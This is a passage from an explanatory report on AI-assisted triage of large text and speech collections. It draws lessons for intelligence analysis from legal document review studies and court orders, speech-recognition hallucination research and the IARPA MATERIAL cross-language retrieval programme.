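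The DeepMind debate, which also had two options, is a closer match. Accuracy was 64.9% with the debate and 67.3% with no help, not a significant difference. People did not overrely on the AI, but they did not benefit from it. They had to read twice as much text as with any other display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Short contrary passages, such as the sentence about irrigation units in the earlier example, might work better than a full argument.

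Seeded test items are messages with known answers that the agency secretly adds to the queue. They would show which reviewers or displays are causing mistakes, and quick feedback could help reviewers improve. Some test messages should have misleading highlights that leave the most important passage unmarked. An agency would need about 200 relevant test messages for each display to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share that reviewers recognize. Testing two displays would add less than 4% to the reading in the example, but it would also raise the share of relevant messages in the queue from 8.3% to 11.5%, which could make reviewers more willing to accept flags. Adding irrelevant test messages as well would limit this effect. The agency would also have to remove every test message before anyone acted on it.

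A second analyst could also read a random share of the flagged messages in full, without seeing the highlights or the first decision. A 5% sample would contain about 545 messages and take about nine hours at a minute each. About 500 would be irrelevant, enough to usefully estimate how often reviewers accept false flags. Only about 45 would be relevant, so if the first reviewer had missed 10% of those, the second would find four or five misses at most. The agency would need to combine several months of samples to estimate the miss rate well. To learn whether highlights caused the mistakes, the agency would have to turn the highlights off for a random share of the first reviews.

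## What does legal document review show about machine triage?

In American lawsuits, a process called discovery lets each side require the other to hand over documents that bear on the case. A large company may have to search millions of emails, and the other side has good reason to ask what the search missed. Lawyers have therefore argued in public about triage errors for decades, while intelligence agencies have published almost nothing on the subject. Lawyers call a document "responsive" if a request covers it, though the search researchers Grossman and Cormack note that people often use "responsive" and "relevant" interchangeably.

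### From keyword search to continuous active learning

In 1985 Blair and Maron published a test of keyword search on about 40,000 documents from a large lawsuit. The legal team revised its searches until the lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found about 20%, largely because they could not guess all the words people had used in the documents.

Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses a trained classifier or a detailed set of rules to find relevant documents. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack reported that one method of each kind was more effective than having people read everything. Only 0.3% to 1.5% of the 569,034 emails in their test were relevant to any one topic. Even so, the results ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision (Cormack and Grossman, 2026, *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review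 for eDiscovery*). Precision can therefore be well above the 8.3% in the opening example even when relevant items are rare.

A year later, in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe, Judge Andrew Peck issued the first court opinion approving TAR. Peck (2026) recalls in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* that he approved it for suitable large cases, provided the lawyers used a reasonable process with quality control and kept the effort proportionate to the case.

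Early TAR systems usually had separate training and review stages. In continuous active learning (CAL), which Ghelani, Cormack and Smucker, in *Refresh Strategies in Continuous Active Learning*, describe as a loop between a reviewer and a model, the two happen together:

1. The lawyers give the system one or more relevant documents, or a short description of what they want.
2. The system trains a classifier and ranks all the unread documents.
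3. A reviewer reads the documents at the top of the list and marks each one relevant or not.
4. The system retrains on every decision so far and ranks the remaining documents again.
5. The review stops when the top of the list contains hardly any relevant documents.

Some versions of continuous active learning (CAL) retrain the classifier after every decision, others after batches that grow as the review proceeds. Another method shows reviewers the documents the classifier is least sure about. The classifier may learn more from each document this way, but someone has to decide when to stop training it. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols*, which Cormack and Grossman published in 2014, found that CAL generally gave better results and didn't require this decision.

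In CAL, a reviewer's decision on a document determines what happens to it and also trains the classifier. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a relevant document, the classifier learns to rank similar documents lower.

### The elusion test

A highlight cannot help with a relevant document that the software never flagged, because no reviewer opens it. The legal team checks for such documents with an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the unflagged documents and the team calculates what share are relevant.

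Suppose a system flags 20,000 of 100,000 documents, and 8,000 of the flagged ones are relevant. Reviewers read a random 2,400 of the 80,000 unflagged documents and find 48 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 2%, which suggests that the system missed about 1,600 relevant documents, so

recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,600) = 83%

Because of sampling error, the true elusion rate could easily be from 1.5% to 2.6%, which would put recall between 79% and 87%.

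A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. If only 2,000 of the flagged documents were relevant, the same 2% elusion rate would mean a recall of 56%. In the opening example, where 0.1% of messages are relevant, a system that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 0.1% and a recall of zero.

The test also depends on the people who read the sample. If they share the misunderstandings of the people who trained the classifier, they will reject the same relevant documents as the classifier and report that nothing is missing. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024), a study of a real lawsuit in which barristers reviewed the documents, found that the test gave "inconsistent and improbably high recall estimates".

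### Can a lawyer read 50 words instead of the document?

Two studies from 2019 tested whether software could find the passage a lawyer would give as the reason for calling a document relevant. Both used 688,294 documents from a finished legal matter. Lawyers had judged 41,739 of these relevant and recorded a reason for each, usually by marking a passage. The researchers kept the 23,791 relevant documents whose marked passage had at least 10 but fewer than 250 words and could be located exactly.

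Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, trained two simple classifiers on word counts. The document model learned from whole documents. The snippet model learned from the marked passages and from random passages in irrelevant documents. The software then cut each relevant document into overlapping snippets and scored them with both models. The table shows how often the highest-scoring snippets overlapped with the lawyer's passage:

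| Snippets | Document model | Snippet model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50-word snippet | 44% | 48% |
| Top three 50-word snippets | 65% | 71% |
| Top five 50-word snippets | 75% | 79% |
| Top 200-word snippet | 60% | 45% |
| Top five 200-word snippets | 89% | 88% |

The average document had 970 words and 39 overlapping 50-word snippets, so the models did much better than chance on long documents. But in a short email, a random snippet would often overlap with the marked passage too.

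The snippet model had a small advantage on 50-word snippets, but it required lawyers to mark thousands of passages. The document model decides which documents to flag, so a passage chosen by the snippet model may be good evidence but have had little effect on that decision, which makes it a poor explanation of the flag.

Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, used only a document model and required a much larger overlap, roughly half the passage. The top 50-word snippet matched in 33% to 35% of documents, and the top five in 67% to 69%. The stricter rule probably explains most of the difference from the 44% and 75% in the table.

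One method of choosing the snippet scored each snippet by itself, and another measured how far the document's score fell when the snippet was removed. Each found the lawyer's passage in about a third of the documents, but both succeeded on only 59% of the documents where at least one did. This fits the earlier finding that sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different things. But combining the methods raised the success rate by only about half a percentage point.

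From these results, Mahoney and colleagues conclude that lawyers could quickly see that at least a third of the documents were relevant by reading only the 50-word snippets. But nobody timed reviewers in either study, or checked whether a lawyer who saw only the snippet would make the right decision. Chhatwal and colleagues calculated their savings from word counts. A lawyer who reads only the top snippet skips 920 of the average document's 970 words.

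That calculation leaves out some of the reading. Lawyers do not know in advance which snippets contain the reason, so they must read on whenever a snippet is inconclusive. The studies also looked for reasons only in relevant documents. A convincing snippet may be enough to accept a flag, but a reviewer can seldom reject one without checking the rest of the document. In the opening example, if snippets were enough for a third of the 900 relevant flagged messages, reviewers would avoid reading 300 messages in full, less than 3% of the 10,890 they have to read. Snippets would save a much larger share of the reading in a legal review where half of the flagged documents are relevant.

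A later study tried to get the benefits of a snippet model without asking lawyers to mark anything. Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, used the document model to choose high-scoring snippets from relevant documents, then trained a second model on them. They had no marked passages to compare with, so they removed each model's chosen snippets and measured how far the document's score fell:

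| Legal matter | Fall, document model | Words removed | Fall, snippet model | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 94 | 0.70 | 190 |
| B | 0.31 | 67 | 0.31 | 97 |
| C | 0.34 | 113 | 0.52 | 218 |

Per word removed, the document model lowered the score more than the snippet model in all three matters. The snippet model seems better on two of them, but it removed about twice as many words there. According to the paper, the extra text partly explains that result. The study involved no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether they would save time.

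The most useful finding for triage may be an incidental one from the 2019 framework study. The researchers scored snippets from documents that the classifier had not flagged. One email thread from the office of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, scored 35 out of 100 for the subject of manatee protection, below the threshold of 50. A single passage opposing boat races in manatee habitat scored 87, but the rest of the thread, a long discussion of administrative matters, scored 3 and diluted the evidence. Multiple-instance learning, described earlier, avoids this by scoring the document on its strongest passage. An agency with an ordinary classifier could instead score the snippets in its unflagged messages, although this would produce more false alarms. It would not replace a random sample, because the same classifier scores the snippets and would still give a low score to a relevant passage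 that it does not recognize.

### The Redgrave dispute

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison between a conventional review and one by aiR for Review, a language model from the legal software company Relativity. Both reviews covered 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

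In the conventional review, active-learning software ranked the documents and a team of 24 people read them. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), published by the company that supplied the team, says that they did not know they were in a study. For the other review, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, which labelled every document. An expert then read a random 1,000 documents without seeing either result and judged 73 relevant. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, and Cormack and Grossman give these figures, measured against the expert's judgments:

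| | aiR | Conventional review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

Cormack and Grossman object that the two reviews did different tasks. In the conventional review, a document had to pass both the software and a human reviewer. In the aiR review, the software alone decided. When they compared the two on the same task, aiR's lead disappeared:

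| Who makes the final decision | Recall, aiR | Recall, active learning |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |
| The human reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |

People made most of the conventional review's misses. Based on the percentages, the active-learning software showed the team 71 of the expert's 73 relevant documents, and the team accepted 47 of them.

Active learning's 97.2% is not fairly comparable with aiR's result, however, because it counts all 34,409 documents the software sent to the team, or 76% of the collection. Judging by its recall and precision, aiR selected only about 22%. Cormack and Grossman accept that using active learning in this way would most likely be considered disproportionate because of the cost of review.

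Their better evidence comes from S-CAL, a version of CAL in which people judge only a sample and the classifier labels the rest. They trained it on 2,000 of the team's decisions, and it roughly matched aiR at both of aiR's usable settings. They developed S-CAL themselves, but it is a decade old and runs on ordinary computers. The result suggests the language model had no large advantage in accuracy.

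aiR's advantage in human effort is harder to dismiss. At the team's average pace, 2,000 decisions would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, while writing aiR's instructions took 18. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges, so nobody outside Relativity knows what aiR would cost to run on a large collection. The comparison also covers only one legal matter, one team and one set of instructions. The opioid lawsuits were famous, so the language model may have learned about them in training, which would not happen with an obscure company's email.

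#### A check that reported 100%

In *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary on the Redgrave study, Cameron notes that the conventional review team checked its work in the standard way, by sampling the documents it had set aside, and concluded that it had found 100% of the relevant material. The expert, who randomly sampled the whole collection, estimated 64%. Cameron explains that the standard check cannot detect a relevant document that a reviewer has read and wrongly rejected.

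The same thing can happen in any triage system. If an analyst dismisses the pumps message because the highlights cover only "pumps" and "farm", the message has been missed, but a test of unflagged messages will never find it. An agency therefore needs to sample the messages its analysts dismissed as well as those its software left unflagged, and the people who read the sample should not know which group each message came from.

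#### How far do reviewers disagree?

All these figures are calculated on the assumption that the expert is right. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. In the sample of 1,000, the expert marked 73 documents as relevant and the team about 123, with 48 in common. The overlap is 48 out of 148, or about 0.32.

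| Reviewers compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Expert and human team | 0.322 |
| Expert and S-CAL | 0.361 |
| Expert and aiR, broad setting | 0.275 |
| Expert and aiR, strict setting | 0.421 |
| Professional reviewers in earlier studies | 0.158 to 0.350 |
| One archivist, judging the same documents twice | 0.602 to 0.806 |

Overlap as low as 0.32 limits what any recall figure can show. A program that copied the team's decisions perfectly would have a recall of 66% and a precision of 39% against this expert, almost exactly the conventional review's results. The difference between 64% and 88% recall may therefore be mainly because the lawyer who wrote aiR's instructions understood the criteria more as the expert did. aiR's strict setting agreed with the expert better than anything else in the comparison, but aiR reached 88% recall only on its broad setting, which agreed with the expert least.

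S-CAL learned only from the team's decisions, yet agreed with the expert slightly more than the team did. A classifier trained on many decisions may average out some of the reviewers' random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole team makes consistently.

#### Corrected or persuaded?

After the blind review, the expert re-examined 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had selected, this time with access to aiR's written reasons and its citations to the text. He changed 10 to relevant and, according to Cameron, moved another six to "borderline". Keeling presents the 10 changes as evidence that the tool can point an expert to documents that deserve a second look.

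Cameron points out that no second expert judged whether the reasons were right or merely convincing. The expert in the test was also never shown reasons for rejecting documents he had accepted. Both objections are sound, especially since written reasons made people accept wrong answers in the earlier experiments. But the expert kept his original view of 135 of the 151 documents, so he was not simply deferring to the tool.

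Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with aiR, since the archivist in the table disagreed with his own earlier judgments without any AI help. A better test would have the expert reread some of the disputed documents with aiR's reasons, some with only the cited passages highlighted, and some with no help. An independent expert could then judge the changes. This would show whether the highlights alone produce the useful corrections.

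### What must each side disclose?

Three American cases from the summer of 2026 dealt with what a party must reveal about its triage software. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, subscribers accused the company of monopolising its market. LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over the files of 19 employees and gave the results to its triage software, aiR. It told the plaintiffs that it had used no training set, that aiR made the final relevance decisions, and that people were checking samples from each category (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*).

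The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the output. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request in an order signed on June 30. An agreement between the parties required each side to disclose only that it was using TAR, and she treated aiR as a form of TAR. Courts allow inquiries into how an opponent searched its files only when there is evidence of a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs' only evidence was that the software would review 204,444 documents, which she found insufficient.

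This makes it hard for the plaintiffs to show a deficiency, because the elusion estimate is one of the few things that could reveal one. They would have to find another sign, such as an email that a witness mentions but LinkedIn never produced. The judge also refused to stop LinkedIn from filtering the documents with search terms first, though she ordered the parties to discuss the terms. This filtering can lower recall. If the search terms find 80% of the relevant documents and aiR finds 88% of those, the combined recall is about 70%, and an elusion test on aiR's rejects alone would not reveal the documents that the search terms missed.

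Two days later, in the same district, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained more from Uber, also on circumstantial evidence. Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents as relevant, and the FTC thought they were applying the request too narrowly. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson as saying there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to hand over 300 random documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant when first training the classifier. He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the production deadline was 11 days away.

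A sample of 300 rejected documents can reveal a serious problem. If 3% of the rejected documents were relevant, the sample would contain about nine of them. Since reviewers rejected 90% of all the documents, they would have missed about a fifth of the relevant material, even if every document they accepted was relevant.

In James v. Cerebras Systems, authors are suing a company over the books it allegedly used to train its language models. Here the parties agreed on far more disclosure than the rules require, and in July the court made their agreement an order. According to Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a party that uses AI to decide what to hand over must disclose:

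- the model, its version and where it runs
- any filtering before the AI review, and the types of document excluded from it
- all the instructions given to the model, with any change disclosed within three business days
- the score thresholds and the number of documents in each category
- the richness, recall, precision and elusion rate found by sampling

The party must also check for invented content and keep a log of its instructions. It can withhold instructions that are trade secrets, but must let the other side's lawyers inspect them. The sample of rejected documents must be large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which requires about 2,400 documents in a large collection. The more usual margin of five points would require about 385.

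If the elusion rate exceeds 3%, the parties must discuss the problem and correct it. The conventional review in the Redgrave study had an elusion rate of about 3%, yet it missed more than a third of the relevant documents. In a collection where fewer than 3% of documents are relevant, a system that flagged nothing would stay within the limit. The duty to report recall is therefore more valuable than the limit on elusion.

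None of the three orders settles whether a party must hand over the tool's reasons and quotations:

| Case | What the party using the software must disclose | The tool's reasons and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte v. LinkedIn | That it is using TAR | The plaintiffs did not ask for them |
| FTC v. Uber | 300 documents that reviewers marked irrelevant | Not in dispute |
| James v. Cerebras | Instructions, settings and test results | Not on the published lists of disclosures |

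Twigger says the Cerebras protocol requires the parties to document how the AI reached its decisions. But neither Twigger's account nor eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the explanation of each document among the things to hand over.

Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, consider it an open question whether courts will order such disclosure. They note that aiR writes two texts for each document: a "rationale" for the decision and a "consideration" against it, which names assumptions or further facts that could reverse it. The consideration would be particularly useful to an opponent looking for wrongly rejected documents. Still, a sample of the documents is better evidence than a sample of explanations. The FTC can read Uber's 300 documents and judge their relevance for itself,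 while a language model's explanation may leave out what affected its decision.

Another court was less willing to leave disclosure to the party doing the searching. In a case about the administration of class action settlements, Judge John Bates allowed TAR only if the parties agreed on a protocol in advance, and required them to validate the results. He wrote that without validation, "discovery would be a black box", according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026).

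### Does the comparison with intelligence hold?

Legal review is a good model for intelligence triage in some respects. In both, people use software to find a small number of relevant items in a large collection, and missing one may matter more than a false alarm. The Redgrave results on human error and disagreement probably apply to intelligence analysts too. But the safeguards in legal review depend on conditions that intelligence agencies often lack.

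A lawsuit usually concerns a fixed collection of documents, so reviewers using CAL can stop when relevant ones become rare. Intercepted messages, however, keep arriving. If a week's review finds no relevant messages, there may be none, or the people under surveillance may have changed how they write. An elusion test covers only the period sampled, so an agency would have to repeat it.

**Enough relevant items to sample.** In the opening example, the 989,110 unflagged messages include 100 relevant ones. A sample of 2,400, enough for the Cerebras protocol, would have a 78% chance of containing none. Analysts would have to read about 99,000 messages to expect to find ten. At a minute each, this would take 1,650 hours, nine times as long as reading all the flagged messages. An agency could save time by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, but it would learn little about relevant messages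 with very low scores.

Such testing also raises a privacy problem that lawyers seldom face to the same degree. A company's lawyers test their software on their client's own files, but an agency would have analysts read thousands of private messages that the software had given them no reason to open. Adding test messages with known answers, as described earlier, avoids this intrusion, but shows only whether the software catches the kinds of message the testers thought of.

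In legal review, an opposing party can challenge the results. The FTC challenged Uber's review because it expected more documents and had lawyers to argue the point. People whose messages an agency collects usually don't know about it, so they can't dispute a flag. Nobody outside the agency is likely to notice a missed message either, unless an attack or a leak reveals it.

In legal document review, a judge can order a party to produce a sample or repeat a search. Some surveillance programmes also have judicial oversight, but a court that approves collecting messages does not necessarily examine how software ranks them afterwards. An inspector general with access to classified material could take over part of the FTC's role by asking for 300 random messages that analysts had dismissed. This check could be stronger than the one the plaintiffs sought in Schulte, because the inspector would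 not need an opponent to show a specific deficiency first.

**Legal review has a stable definition of relevance.** Lawyers work from a written request, and changing it takes negotiation or a court order. An analyst's question may change overnight, for example from who is shipping pumps to who is paying for them. A system that learns continuously would still rank messages by decisions about the old question. A language model with written criteria adapts more easily, but earlier measurements of its recall no longer apply. Even with a fixed written standard, the expert and the team in the Redgrave study agreed on only about a third of the documents that either considered relevant. Analysts whose question is still changing may well agree on a smaller share.

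## What happens when the text is a machine transcript or translation?

When an intercept is a phone call in a foreign language, a speech recogniser turns the audio into a transcript and a translation system turns that into English. If either makes a mistake, the classifier scores the wrong words and the display may highlight them.

In this invented example, a caller says in French, "Les pompes partent vendredi. Change pas les papiers." This means "The pumps ship Friday. Don't change the papers." Informal spoken French often drops the "ne" from "ne … pas", which leaves one short word to carry the negation, and the recogniser misses it:

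| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Caller | "Change pas les papiers" |
| Transcript | "Change les papiers" |
| Translation | "Change the papers" |
| Classifier | 0.93, flagged |
| Highlight | "Change the papers" |

The score uses the weights from the earlier linear model, with the caller's number in place of the sender's domain. Removing the highlighted phrase lowers the score to 0.55, below the threshold of 0.80, so the highlight is faithful. But the caller said the opposite of the highlighted phrase. A deletion test on the English text cannot detect this error, because it measures only how the phrase affects the classifier's score, and the classifier never received the audio.

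### How errors compound

Suppose a key phrase survives transcription 85% of the time and translation 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the phrase survives both about 77% of the time (0.85 × 0.90). If the flag depends on that phrase and the classifier catches 90% of the phrases that survive, the system finds about 69% of the relevant calls. Out of 1,000 relevant calls, it would miss about 310, compared with 100 if the text were perfect.

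The errors are probably not independent. If the phrases that are hard to transcribe are also hard to translate, the losses overlap and up to 85% could survive. But a translation system that scores 90% on clean text will probably do worse on a transcript with mistakes in the neighbouring words. An agency should therefore measure survival after both steps on real calls instead of multiplying two vendors' figures.

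### Text that nobody said

Speech recognisers can also produce fluent sentences that have no basis in the audio. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's recogniser Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people.

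At those rates, a million recordings would yield about 3,800 transcripts with harmful inventions, nearly four times the number of relevant messages in the opening example. Most of the inventions would be irrelevant to export controls, but a threat classifier might flag many of them. The rate on intercepted calls could be higher or lower. Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions in recordings with long pauses, which are common in the speech of people with aphasia but also occur in ordinary calls.

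Newer studies mostly test recordings without any speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Barański and colleagues, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of them. In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), the same model produced text for 99.97% of recordings of city noise, while a recogniser of a different type did so for 13.5%. The two Whisper figures presumably differ because the studies used different sounds of different lengths. Many of the invented transcripts are harmless. More than half of the city recordings came out as "so", and only 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens.

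*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three recognisers other than Whisper (Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR) also invented text, for 25% to 29% of a set of noise files. The paper's own system, which learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is, did so for 4.5%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) cut Whisper's rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting its internal values as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. They also found that these values differ measurably when the model is inventing text, so a display could use them to warn the reviewer.

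Invented sentences that fit the conversation are harder to spot. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added, "My wife, whom I loved so much." A list of Whisper's most common inventions, such as the one in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), can catch stock phrases but would miss that sentence.

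Comparing the output of two recognisers may catch a hallucinated word, provided the recognisers are really different. Some popular recognisers learned from Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that they can inherit its defects. Another check is to silence the audio that a highlighted word supposedly came from and transcribe the call again. If the word still appears, the recogniser did not need that audio to produce it. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) is about this kind of measurement.

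### What MATERIAL found

The largest public test of triage across languages is IARPA's MATERIAL programme. It ran for 47 months from October 2017 and covered nine languages, including Somali, Pashto and Kazakh, according to IARPA's *MATERIAL* (2022). Most were "low-resource" languages, with little text or speech available for training software. Users had to be able to judge each document's relevance from its English summary, according to NIST's *IARPA Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language (MATERIAL)*. On average, only 0.13% of the documents in the evaluation collection were relevant to a query, according to *Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (2021). That is close to the 0.1% in the opening example.

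The programme scored each search system as

1 − (miss rate + 40 × false-alarm rate)

A perfect system scores 1 and a system that returns nothing scores 0. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ranked Lists*, give the results of three teams for the last three languages. These are the best scores for each:

| Language | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 0.842 | 0.719 |
| Kazakh | 0.825 | 0.742 |
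| Georgian | 0.850 | 0.795 |

Every team did worse on speech than on text in every language. Transcription errors probably explain much of the gap, though the recordings and the texts were different documents.

Finding the document was only half the task. The final report of a team led by Columbia University, McKeown, Hirschberg and colleagues (2021), in *System for Cross-Language Information Processing, Translation and Summarization (SCRIPTS)*, shows what happened when crowdworkers read the English summaries and decided which documents to keep:

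| Language of the documents | Relevant documents kept | Irrelevant documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili, Tagalog and Somali | 32% to 52% | 86% to 94% |
| Farsi, text | 75% | 80% |
| Farsi, speech | 77% | 84% |
| Kazakh, text | 87% | 73% |
| Kazakh, speech | 91% | 67% |

With the first three languages, readers rejected about half or more of the relevant documents that the software had correctly found. McKeown and colleagues first assumed that their summaries were leaving out the relevant sentences, but later discovered that the sentences were there and the translation did not contain the word the user had searched for. Clumsy translations also caused mistakes, because readers overlooked the search word or were unsure what it meant in a garbled sentence. Highlighting helped with this, since without it crowdworkers often marked a summary as irrelevant even when it contained the search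 word.

#### Putting the search word into the translation

For Kazakh and Georgian, the team tried retranslating a sentence and forcing the software to use the search word. In a test on Kazakh summaries that lacked the word, the share of relevant documents that readers wrongly rejected fell from 39.1% to 19.1%. But the share of irrelevant documents they accepted rose from 36.5% to 63.1%, because the software could insert the word even where the original had nothing like it. With a stricter rule for choosing which summaries to retranslate, readers rejected 22.9% of relevant documents and accepted 47.7% of irrelevant ones.

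By the break-even formula used earlier, even the stricter version improves accuracy only if more than about 41% of these summaries are relevant. At 8.3% precision, it would lower accuracy by about nine percentage points. Forced translation also makes highlighting untrustworthy, because when an analyst searches for "bribe", the software writes "bribe" into the translation and the display highlights it as evidence. A display that uses forced translations should label them and show the ordinary translation alongside.

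### Original language or English translation?

An agency can avoid some of these mistakes by running the classifier on the original language. Agarwal and colleagues write that searching a translation can work no better than the translation itself, and that a single translation shows only one of a word's possible meanings. "Pompes", for example, means pumps, but it is also slang for shoes.

Their system keeps the alternatives. For speech, one of its methods estimates the probability that an English word is relevant to a foreign sentence as

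max over foreign words w of p(English word | w) × p(w)

where p(w) is the recogniser's probability that the speaker said w. Suppose the line is noisy, and the recogniser gives 0.55 to "bombes" (bombs) and 0.45 to "pompes". If "pompes" means pumps 80% of the time, the probability for "pump" is 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. A system that kept only the likeliest transcript would have translated the sentence as "The bombs ship Friday", and a search for pumps would have missed it. Worse, a search for bombs would have found it and highlighted the word.

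If several sentences might contain the word, the system combines their probabilities as 1 − Π(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given sentence contains it. With three such sentences at 0.36 each, the probability that the call contains the word is 74%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful if a speaker pronounces the word the same way each time.

McKeown and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. Their direct-matching model compares English search words with the foreign sentence and never translates it. The figures are mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the list (100 is perfect):

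| Method | Somali text | Somali speech | Swahili text | Swahili speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translation, then English search | 9.4 | 8.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 |
| Search using many possible word translations | 11.1 | 8.6 | 20.4 | 13.8 |
| Direct matching | 13.1 | 11.2 | 22.7 | 17.7 |

Translation has improved greatly since then, so the gap may be much smaller today. The test also used search words, while a triage classifier looks for a subject. The results are still a good reason to keep alternative readings for languages with little training data.

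Classifying the translation is practical because an agency needs only one English classifier and reviewers can read whatever it highlights. A classifier for the original language needs either labelled examples in that language or a multilingual model, and an English reader can't judge its highlights without a translation. The agency could also run both and compare the scores. A large difference would be a useful sign of a translation error, but the comparison would not catch the missing "pas" in the French example, because both scores would be based on the same faulty transcript.

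### Carrying a highlight back to the audio

If the classifier reads English, the software can trace its highlight back to the recording:

1. An attribution method marks "Change the papers" in the translation.
2. A word aligner, a program that estimates which words translate which, links the phrase to "Change les papiers".
3. The recogniser has recorded when each word begins and ends, so the software finds that these three run from, say, 3.2 to 4.0 seconds.
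4. The display shades the French words and adds a button that plays that part of the call.

A French speaker who pressed the button would hear "pas" between "change" and "les" and know at once that the flag was wrong, but an English speaker would probably not notice anything wrong.

The second step is the weakest, because translation often doesn't work word by word. These invented examples show typical failures:

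| Difficulty | In the call | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom | "graisser la patte" (to bribe, literally "to grease the paw") | The aligner links "bribe" only to "graisser", which looks innocent in a call about pumps |
| Negation | "Change pas les papiers" | Even if the transcript is right, the highlight skips "pas" and marks the words around it |
| Slang or dialect | "pompes" (shoes) | The highlight goes back to the right word with the wrong meaning |
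| Name | Monsieur Boulanger | The translation says "the baker", and no name is left to highlight |
| Code-switching (mixing languages) | "Le shipping, c'est vendredi" | The aligner has no French word to link with "shipping" |

Names cause trouble even earlier, because a recogniser can replace a name missing from its vocabulary with words that sound similar. McKeown and colleagues describe an index of sounds as well as words, which lets software search for terms the recogniser doesn't know and find the times at which they may occur. Their system also discarded documents that seemed to be in the wrong language. This filter worked very well in the programme's tests, but it could remove a call whose speakers keep switching between two languages.

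Errors also arise because recognisers usually cut audio where the speaker pauses, so a segment may contain half a sentence or several run together. If a cut separates "don't" from "change the papers", the highlighted segment may be misleading even if the translation of each part is correct. McKeown and colleagues used film subtitles to train a program that corrects the cuts, which improved search of conversational speech in Lithuanian and Bulgarian.

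Leave-one-out removal can also test the source words without an aligner, if the software retranslates the transcript after each deletion. This would show which French words produced the flag, though deleting a word may change how the words around it are translated.

### Does marking doubtful words help?

A display can mark the words that are most likely to be wrong. The best evidence on this comes from Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, a trial involving 42 professional translators. In the main test, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. They worked with no highlights or with one of three kinds:

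- words that at least two of three other professionals had changed
- words that a trained error-detection model had marked
- words about which the translation system itself was uncertain, judging by how much their probabilities varied over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. Speed depended more on the individual translator and the type of text. Two-thirds of the translators were slower on medical abstracts with highlights than in their own later work without them, some taking twice as long. On social media texts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. With highlights, the Italian group edited more, changing 12% to 16% of the text compared with 5% without them, while the Dutch group edited less, changing 9% to 11% compared with 14%.

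The result most relevant to triage is that translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the serious errors the researchers had planted than translators without. There were 13 of these errors, such as reversed negations and altered numbers. Highlights based on the system's own uncertainty marked all 13 in both languages. Most translators nevertheless said that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would have missed, and some called the highlights a distraction. Only three translators worked with each combination of language and display, so the exact figures are uncertain.

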